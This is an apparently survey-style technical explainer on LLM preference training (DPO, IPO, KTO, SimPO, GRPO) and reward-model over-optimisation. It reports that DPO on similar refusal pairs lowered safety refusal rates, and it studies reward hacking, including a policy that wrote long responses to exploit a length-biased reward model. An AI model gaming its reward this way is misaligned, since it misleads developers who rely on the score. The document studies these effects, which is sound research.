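| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

The first row is harmless, since "yes" means the same as "Yes". In the other rows, some of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning. This can happen because the model's last layer stores a vector for each token, and training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves its hidden state along the difference between their vectors. Whatever the vectors share, such as negation, largely cancels out of that difference, and the remainder can point towards "Yes".

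The same thing can happen with full responses. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two responses to each request from the model being trained and labelled refusals as better. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on test requests.

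To find the pairs responsible, the team summed the model's hidden states over all the tokens in each response and compared the two sums. The more similar the sums were, the more the chosen response's probability fell. Edit distance, which counts differences in the text, didn't predict the effect. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar hidden states prevented the drop in refusals. Adding an SFT term for the chosen response also prevented it but raised refusal rates less.

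DPO has improved many general-purpose assistants despite these problems, so displacement is probably often harmless there. The lost probability can go to a synonym or a reworded answer. Displacement is more dangerous when a small change in wording reverses the meaning, or when nearly all the pairs contain two good responses.

### IPO, KTO and SimPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from Azar and colleagues, changes DPO's loss to deal with overfitting. A preference pair usually appears in the data once, with one label. Taken literally, that label means judges would prefer the winner every time, and under Bradley–Terry only an infinite gap in reward gives a probability of 1. DPO can therefore keep lowering its loss by widening the gap, whatever the value of β, and the KL penalty becomes ineffective. A separate reward model offers some protection because in practice it gives finite scores.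 *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the loss of this protection as one reason for IPO.

IPO replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with the probability that a response beats one drawn from a fixed policy. This can't exceed 1, so a unanimous preference no longer calls for an infinite gap. The resulting loss is a squared error in the same log-ratios:

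$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The parameter τ plays the role of β. At τ = 0.1 the target gap is 5 nats, and a larger gap raises the loss. But the pair whose chosen response gained 2 nats and whose rejected response lost 3 hits this target exactly, and so does the pair whose responses lost 4 and 9. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits the ratio between the two responses but not the probability of either. Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO as well.

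A fixed target can also be too small to reverse the reference model's ranking. If the target is 5 nats and the reference model makes the rejected response 8 nats more likely than the chosen one, a policy with zero IPO loss will still make the rejected response 3 nats more likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) derives the general condition.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) removes the need for pairs. Each training example is one response with a label of good or bad, which is much easier to collect. The name refers to prospect theory, the two psychologists' account of how people value gains and losses against a reference point. In KTO that point, $z$, is an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model. The loss for a response with log-ratio $\ell$ is, up to a weight for each label,

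$$1 - \sigma(\beta(\ell - z)) \ \text{ for a good response}, \qquad 1 - \sigma(\beta(z - \ell)) \ \text{ for a bad one}$$

With β = 0.1 and $z$ set to zero for simplicity, a good response that gains 2 nats has a loss of 0.45, and one that loses 4 nats has a loss of 0.60. Making a good response less likely therefore raises the loss, whatever happens to the bad ones. The drawback is that KTO never directly compares two answers to the same question. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that DPO consistently did better than KTO in preliminary reasoning tests where pairs were available.

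Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), from Meng and colleagues, drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the response's length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and γ is the margin by which the chosen response should outscore the rejected one. Suppose a chosen response of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −80 and a rejected one of 300 tokens has −180. The chosen response is more likely as a whole, but its average per token is −0.8 against −0.6 for the rejected one, so under SimPO the pair counts as wrongly ranked. Averaging stops a response from winning through length alone. Leaving out the reference model saves memory, but it also removes the only term in the loss that ties the policy to its starting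 point, so developers have to rely on small learning rates and short training. A compromise is to keep DPO's reference model and divide the log-ratios by length.

| Method | Training data | Reference model | What lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | Widening the gap between log-ratios, without limit |
| IPO | Pairs | Yes | Bringing that gap to 1/(2τ) nats |
| KTO | Single responses labelled good or bad | Yes | Moving each response to the correct side of a reference point |
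| SimPO | Pairs | No | Widening the gap between average log-probabilities per token |

### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe, the reference model generates the response pairs. Developers often reuse public datasets instead, with responses written by other models. Rafailov and colleagues suggest reducing this mismatch by first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen responses. Even if the pairs match the model's responses at the start, they match less well as training changes the policy. If the policy develops a new flaw, no rejected response in the data will show it.

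In each round of iterative DPO, developers sample new pairs from the latest policy, label them, and run DPO on them. Online DPO does the same in small batches throughout training. Both methods need a quick way to label new pairs, which in practice means a reward model or an AI judge. They therefore lose most of the advantage DPO gained by doing without a reward model, though the update is still simpler than PPO's.

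Fresh sampling also changes the goal of some of these methods. Offline IPO trains a policy to do well against a fixed opponent. If both responses come from the current policy, the opponent improves along with it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* shows that the goal of training is then an equilibrium, meaning a policy that no other policy beats on average once the KL penalty is included. Such a policy can exist even when preferences are circular, which Bradley–Terry scores can't fit.

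Pairs freshly sampled from the model being trained are not always better. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, training on such on-policy pairs lowered refusal rates, and two samples from one model tend to be alike. When Razin and colleagues trained on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models, they saw neither likelihood displacement nor a drop in refusals. A team that samples its own pairs should therefore discard those in which the two responses are nearly the same.

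### Learning from the gap between two weak models

If the contrast within a pair is what matters, the chosen response may not have to be very good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, first tested this with a trivial skill, writing bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response. After SFT on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that favoured three headings over two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. DPO had taught the model to write more headings rather than to write three. This explains how a model can surpass its training data, and how DPO can take a preference much too far.

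Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, a full post-training recipe that takes responses from many strong models and has GPT-4o rate them, at a cost of about $10,000. They kept its prompts and its 8-billion-parameter SFT model, but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from a smaller one in the same family, without using a judge to assess the pairs. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks.

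| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several much stronger models | 63.0 |

The best pair comes from a model about as good as the one being trained, so the second and third rows are the clearest examples of a stronger model learning from weaker ones. SFT on the weaker models' responses lowered the score.

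Geng and colleagues give a proof for logistic regression, where each model is a vector and its accuracy depends on its angle to the true vector. Subtracting the weaker teacher's vector from the stronger teacher's gives a vector that points partly towards the true one, even if both teachers are poor. In high dimensions the teachers' mistakes are usually unrelated to the student's, so they do little harm unless training goes on too long.

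A gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses did not always improve the model. The 8-billion-parameter model got worse when trained on pairs that favoured responses from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The log-probabilities of both responses fell during training, which suggests that DPO was lowering the probability of rejected responses that were better than the model's own.

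Ai2 used the method with one strong and one weak teacher for its open Olmo 3 models. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the chosen responses come from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, more SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B itself scored 83.2. DPO on the pairs instead raised the score from 70.3 to 72.9. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reused these pairs on a model that routes each token to a few of many sub-networks. DPO at first made it less accurate than the SFT model, but helped once the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly between the sub-networks.

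It is less clear what the model learns from the gap. Lee and colleagues paired mathematics solutions from a single model in all four combinations of right and wrong. DPO raised the trained model's accuracy from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning steps matters more than the final answer. The gains are small, though, and since they persist when the labels are reversed, they may have little to do with the labels. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, however, reversing the pairs removed the gain.

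Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, raise a more serious objection. If one model writes all the chosen responses and another all the rejected ones, DPO can learn to tell the models apart by their style. If the first uses bullet points in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the second in a share $p_r$, a classifier that looks only at bullet points will pick the chosen response with accuracy

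$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Shares of 80% and 30% give 75%, and collecting more pairs doesn't reduce that figure. In one of their datasets, a simple classifier could perfectly separate chosen from rejected mathematics answers by formatting alone, without using length.

Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on pairs from several such model combinations, and its average score fell by 0.14 points. Training on the original dataset, which has responses from many models and labels from an AI judge, raised the score by 4.80 points. This conflicts with the results of Geng and colleagues, whose pairs worked as well as the judged data on both base models they tried, the smaller of which had 7 billion parameters. Most of the models Curci and colleagues trained were smaller or older than those, and the pairs also came from different models, so it isn't clear which difference explains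 the conflict. A small team could find out which kind of data works better for its own model by running DPO once on each.

### Does an explicit reward model still help?

In their work on statistical rejection sampling, Liu and colleagues argue that a separate reward model still helps direct preference optimisation, because comparing two responses is easier to learn than writing a good one. The reward model can therefore learn more than the policy from the same human labels, and the policy can benefit by training on new pairs that the reward model labels. Later evidence supports using a reward model this way more strongly than it supports their explanation of why it helps.

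In the main comparison, training on pairs labelled by a reward model worked better than training on the original human pairs. But the reward model had 11 billion parameters and the policy 770 million, so the gain may have come simply from the reward model's larger size. A second test used an 11-billion-parameter policy and again measured how often another language model preferred the policy's responses to the reference responses.

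| Training pairs | Forum-post summaries | Assistant dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Existing human pairs | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| Sampled from the SFT model, labelled by the reward model | 85.7% | 66.8% |
| Chosen by statistical rejection sampling, labelled by the reward model | 86.0% | 70.3% |

At equal size, the advantage nearly vanishes on summaries but remains large on dialogue. Human raters saw only the small policy's summaries. They chose those from DPO on the existing human pairs 21% of the time and those from DPO on pairs sampled from the SFT model 10% of the time, the reverse of the automatic ranking. The new pairs also differ from the human pairs in both labeller and responses, so the gain on dialogue could come from training on text closer to the policy's own.

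Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best set of response pairs and changed nothing else. GPT-4o agreed with the original rule, which always preferred the larger model's response, 80.5% of the time. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, against 63.4 for the one trained on the rule's labels, so using a judge did not raise the average when the responses already differed clearly in quality.

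The Olmo 3 team tested judged pairs and size-based pairs separately and together on its 7-billion-parameter chat model.

| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| GPT-judged pairs, mostly from strong models | 55.4 |
| GPT-judged pairs, with weak models included and the worst response rejected | 57.4 |
| Size-based pairs | 57.6 |
| Size-based and GPT-judged pairs together | 60.4 |

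The judge helped most when combined with the size rule, which suggests that the two provide different information. However, about 70% of the gain over size-based pairs alone comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The second and third rows also show that a judge can't compensate when the responses are all about equally good.

Curci and colleagues tried to avoid using a judge by drawing responses from nine models ranked by benchmark score. This improved on single pairs for three of the four models they trained, but the results were still well below those from judged data. A direct test of Liu and colleagues' explanation would require training a reward model and a policy of the same size on the same responses and labels, which none of these experiments did.

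## What does reinforcement learning gain over filtering and direct optimisation?

Reinforcement learning samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. In controlled comparisons, it usually beats both DPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning when those methods train on responses collected beforehand. Its advantage shrinks, and sometimes disappears, when they also train on samples from the current policy.

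### The policy-gradient step

For one prompt, the expected reward is the sum of every response's reward times its probability. A change in the weights affects only the probabilities, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

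Developers estimate the right-hand side by sampling a few responses, multiplying each one's gradient by its reward, and averaging. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The formula doesn't require the gradient of the reward, so the reward can come from a unit test.

SFT would also use the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ if $y$ were a response in its dataset. Davis and Recht therefore describe most reinforcement learning on language models as supervised learning on the model's own outputs. If a correct response gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0, the incorrect ones contribute nothing to the gradient, and a REINFORCE step is a step of fine-tuning on newly sampled correct responses.

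Most algorithms also subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the average reward, from each response's reward. The difference is the response's *advantage*. If two responses have rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, plain REINFORCE pushes the probability of both up. With a baseline of 0.8, their advantages are +0.1 and −0.1, so the weaker response's probability is pushed down instead. A fixed baseline doesn't change the average update, because probabilities always sum to 1, but it makes an estimate from a few samples much less noisy.

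### PPO and GRPO

Strictly, a policy-gradient method should discard its samples after one update, since they came from a policy that has now changed. PPO takes several updates from each batch by correcting for the change. For every token it computes the ratio $s_t$ between the token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that wrote it, and then maximises

$$\min\big(s_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(s_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

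where $A_t$ is the token's advantage and "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits. Take a token that had a probability of 0.50, with $\epsilon$ = 0.2. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once the probability reaches 0.60. If its advantage is negative, there is nothing more to gain below 0.40.

PPO gets its advantages from a *critic*, a second network that predicts the final reward from the response so far. If the prediction rises after a token, that token has a positive advantage. The critic must be trained alongside the policy, which adds computation and tuning.

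Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, does without the critic. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{d}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $d$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each incorrect answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

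| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO gives a large weight to a rare success on a hard prompt and to a rare failure on an easy one. If the sampled responses to a prompt are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the group mean and the prompt gives no learning signal. This effectively filters out such prompts, so GRPO's gains over rejection sampling may come from data selection.

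### GRPO against filtering on the same prompts

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested this possibility on a counting task with one whole-number answer per problem. One problem is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the median. Both methods trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to Qwen3-4B-Base, and kept the model's original weights frozen.

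The experiment crossed the two methods with three sets of prompts, making six arms, and ran each arm with three random seeds. The easy set had 100 problems that the base model usually solved. The mixed set had 100 problems of all difficulties. The curated set had the 73 problems from the mixed set that the base model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts, which are the ones that would give GRPO a training signal at the start.

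For rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), Chaudhry drew 192 responses per prompt from the base model, once, and trained on the correct ones. GRPO drew its responses from the current policy over 300 steps. Both methods had 19,200 responses on the easy and mixed sets, but RFT had only 14,016 on the curated set. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for RFT on each set of prompts, 27 runs in all, but ran GRPO on a single recipe taken largely from earlier work, so poor tuning of the baseline is unlikely to explain a GRPO win. The base model scored 67.3% on the 300 test problems.

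| Method | Easy prompts | Mixed prompts | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT, sampled once | 65.9% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| RFT, three rounds of sampling | – | – | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 78.8% | 77.8% |

GRPO beat RFT by 8 to 11 points on every prompt set. Before any training, Chaudhry predicted that curated prompts would give RFT most of GRPO's advantage. RFT scored 2.7 points lower with the curated prompts than with the mixed set, a difference small enough to be noise. Curation also made no clear difference to GRPO, which already ignored uninformative groups. On the mixed prompts, the share of such groups rose from under 30% early in training to over 60% at the end.

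Most of GRPO's gain came on hard problems. The base model solved 29% of these and the RFT models between 23% and 30%, while the model trained with GRPO on mixed prompts solved 58%. RFT provided little training on hard problems, because only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses in its mixed training set came from hard prompts.

Sampling again from the improved model helped somewhat. Three rounds of RFT on the curated prompts recovered 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. That figure is rough because this version also trained for longer and on more responses, and rerunning the same model on another machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

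Two control runs replaced the correctness reward. The model's score fell to 47.7% with a random reward and was 63.7% with a format reward, given for stating a final answer, right or wrong. The gain on this task therefore depended on rewarding correct answers. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, however, the format reward did as well as the correctness reward (93.2%, against 92.7% to 93.3% for GRPO and 88.0% for the base model).

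GRPO's longer responses complicate its comparison with RFT. Responses that reached the limit of 4,352 tokens counted as wrong, and GRPO's reached it more often. On the test problems, GRPO's lead was still 6.0 to 7.8 points when Chaudhry counted every cut-off RFT response as correct. On a separate set of larger problems, 20% to 55% of GRPO's responses reached the limit, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from these results.

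The experiment covers one synthetic task and one small model. Single-round RFT barely improved on the base model, so GRPO's lead over RFT is nearly as large as its gain over the base model. A better RFT recipe might close some of that gap, and Chaudhry suggests capping the number of responses per prompt. GRPO also differed from RFT in several ways at once: it learned from failures, compared responses within a group, refreshed its samples 300 times and used a higher learning rate on the curated set.

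### When filtering keeps up

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller gap. They trained two models on competition mathematics and compared several algorithms, including RAFT, the filtering loop that keeps only the best responses, and RAFT++, their improved version, which adds PPO's ratio and clipping. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

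| Method | Learns from failures? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8% | – |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models while training only on correct answers. The source of the samples could reconcile this with Chaudhry's result. RAFT sampled from the current policy at every iteration, with prompts from a pool of about 860,000. Chaudhry's RFT made four or eight passes over one batch of samples from the base model, on at most 100 prompts. Its training data therefore did not reflect how the model's mistakes changed during training, and included few problems to generalise from.

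The comparison may also depend on what the model learns. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short reinforcement-learning runs mainly taught formatting, and that longer training brought a smaller gain in reasoning. If much of the jump from 23.6% to over 50% came from learning how to present an answer, any method that trains on correct responses would teach the same thing, and the algorithms would perform similarly. The missing experiment is RFT on Chaudhry's counting task with new samples at every step and equal numbers per prompt.

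### PPO, DPO and fresh preference pairs

For preference rewards, the first comparison was between PPO and DPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves that any policy PPO can reach also minimises DPO's loss, but that PPO cannot reach every policy that does. Suppose the reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and the only preference pair favours A over B. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% has the lowest possible DPO loss because it never writes B. PPO would avoid C because the KL penalty for writing it is infinite.

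"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" reports that PPO beat DPO in every experiment, from dialogue to programming contests. PPO needed careful settings, including large batches and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. The paper's best-known figure, a rise from 16.4% to 22.4% on contest problems, compares a PPO-trained model with DeepMind's older AlphaCode, so it doesn't measure PPO's advantage over DPO.

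PPO and DPO differ in both the loss and the data. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) also lists the reward model and the training prompts as possible influences on PPO's results. A cleaner test keeps the loss fixed and changes only where the responses come from. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such a test in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They trained with IPO's loss once on a fixed dataset (offline) and once on pairs sampled from the current policy (online), using a large preference model in place of human judges. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally gave better responses, and its best result was higher on all four datasets.

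Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, repeated the comparison at Meta with a more recent model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied how often DPO got new samples. A verifier scored the mathematics answers, and a reward model scored the chat responses. The last two columns show scores on two chat benchmarks, with GPT-4o as judge.

| Method | Samples come from | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
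|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO | Starting model only | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO | Policy, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO | Current policy | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Current policy | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The starting model generated the offline pairs, and the same verifier or reward model labelled them, so neither text from another model nor worse labels can explain the gap. With fresh samples, DPO and GRPO did about equally well. In mathematics, even updating every 100 steps was enough and scored 58.9, but that interval made training unstable on chat prompts. The chat scores need some caution because the reward model favoured long responses and the policy learned to write them. The team partly countered this by correcting for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep.

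By contrast, *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, found that offline DPO improved on the baseline while online DPO performed about the same as it. *CroCo* attributes this to biases in the external reward model, which a policy amplifies when it trains on live scores of its own output. But Meta's chat experiment also used an external reward model, and online training did much better than offline training. How well the reward model suits the policy and the language probably matters more than whether it is external.

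### Why fresh samples help

Online training seems to owe its advantage to pairs that resemble what the policy writes at the moment it trains on them, rather than to a wider range of responses. Tang and colleagues tested the effect of range by saving every pair from an online run and using the collection as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared on three of the four datasets, although the model saw the same text with the same labels. A little shuffling did no harm, which fits Meta's finding that slightly stale samples work well.

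Using better responses didn't close the gap either. Tang and colleagues built an offline dataset from the finished online policy's responses, which were much better, but training on it improved the SFT model only slightly.

There is still a puzzle here, which Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) set out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. A reward model learns everything it knows from the human preference pairs, so its labels on new samples can't contain any information about human preferences that the pairs didn't. They prove that, under idealised conditions, RLHF and DPO end at the same policy if reward models and policies can express the same set of rewards. (A verifier is different, because each check against the answer key does add information.)

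Swamy and colleagues propose that judging is easier to learn than generating. A reward model can find a fairly simple rule for what makes a good summary, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO searches among all policies. Liu and colleagues made a similar argument for keeping a reward model, but their experiments didn't isolate this effect. Swamy and colleagues came much closer to isolating it by training reward models and policies of the same size from the same checkpoint on the same human labels, using DPO's loss throughout.

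Online training still had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher across a range of dataset sizes. The reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than the policies did when used as judges. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples merely make the optimisation easier.

They then tested two tasks where judging a response should be no easier than writing one. The first was writing two-word summaries, where online training gained about one point at most. In the second, where online training gained nothing, the reward was word overlap with a reference summary, which a judge can't compute without in effect knowing that summary. Both results fit the explanation, but the two-word result also fits others. For example, there are far fewer possible two-word responses, so a fixed dataset covers more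 of them and fresh samples add less.

The value of training on incorrect answers is less clear. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed down as its responses became less varied. GRPO's responses stayed more varied, and it overtook RAFT++. But raising the upper clipping limit also preserved variety and improved RAFT++ late in training, so training on incorrect answers isn't the only way to get this benefit.

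Training on incorrect answers can do harm if the algorithm treats them crudely. Xiong and colleagues' REINFORCE gave every incorrect answer a reward of −1 with no baseline, so a prompt with only wrong answers made all of them less likely without providing a correct one to reinforce. Dropping those prompts gave the largest improvement in their tests, and they conclude that GRPO works well mainly because it ignores such prompts. This explanation is incomplete, because subtracting the group's mean reward also cancels the effect of those prompts, yet REINFORCE with that change alone did no better.

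In Meta's mathematics experiments, pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one worked no better than using a single random pair. Some contrast between correct and incorrect answers may still be useful.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts already has the ability in some sense, but a user who asks once will rarely see it. Researchers distinguish ability from reliability by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@64 unchanged, it has made existing abilities more reliable.

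Chaudhry found that GRPO raised average single-sample accuracy from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the base model solved 98.0% and the GRPO models 95.7% to 96.7%, a difference within the margin of error. Because the base model already solved 98%, the test left almost no room to detect a new ability. Similarly, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

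Reinforcement learning may also change only a small part of each response. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work in which the training mostly affected a few tokens, at points where the response could go in different directions. Inserting the trained model's tokens at those points gave the base model most of the accuracy gain.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which abilities a model had before reinforcement learning. They used SFT to teach a small model an unfamiliar arithmetic, with solutions that worked forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or a mixture of the two, and then ran GRPO on longer problems. Accuracy levelled off at about 60% when the model had learned only the forwards strategy and about 50% when it had learned only the backwards one. When it had learned both, accuracy passed 95%, mainly because the model learned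 which strategy suited which problem. The model also got better at carrying out the strategies, but the team saw no new strategy appear.

Whether reinforcement learning can teach a model new behaviour depends partly on the reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation. When only the full quotation earned a reward, a model that started with a 3.5% chance of writing it learned to do so after a slow start, but one that started with a 0.5% chance never did. At those starting rates, a group of eight responses would contain at least one success 25% of the time for the first model and 4% for the second. They report that with partial credit for getting closer, reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the base model would almost never produce. Partial credit is much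 harder to define for an unsolved problem than for a known sentence.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can also take a model beyond what its base model can do. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a middle position, in which reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do and may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. For problems well past that edge, the survey cites evidence that training on a stronger model's solutions does raise pass@k.

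## What happens when a reward model is optimised too hard?

Responses keep scoring higher while their real quality falls. A reward model approximates human judgement, so raising its score improves responses only up to a point. Beyond that, training or selection increasingly turns up responses that the model scores too highly. This over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking by a threshold past which true reward drops while the reward model's score and the KL divergence from the reference model both keep rising.

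### Gold and proxy rewards

Tracking the decline with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The OpenAI team labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

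Gold reward rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α measures the early gain and β measures how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Each method has its own values of α and β. The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then found that it held up to N = 60,000.

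Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-N, and suppose that the proxy score is 1.2 times $d$. (Real proxy scores rise roughly, but not exactly, in a straight line.) The usual best-of-N formula for KL then gives:

| N | d | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 3.44 | 0.81 |
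| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Here the peak is at $d = 2$, or 147 samples, but a developer who saw only the proxy scores would have no reason to stop there. Stopping far too early does little harm, though, since 16 samples already give 90% of the peak reward.

Larger proxies have a smaller β, so the gold reward peaks higher and after more samples. If β fell from 0.25 to 0.20 in this example, the peak would rise to 1.25 and come at about 1,400 samples. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while four times as many new comparisons improved it substantially. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than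 one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find an equally neat rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

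where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, the data can't support any further gain. Developers should therefore raise the KL limit only with the logarithm of the data. Returns to data are also slow: going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about a quarter.

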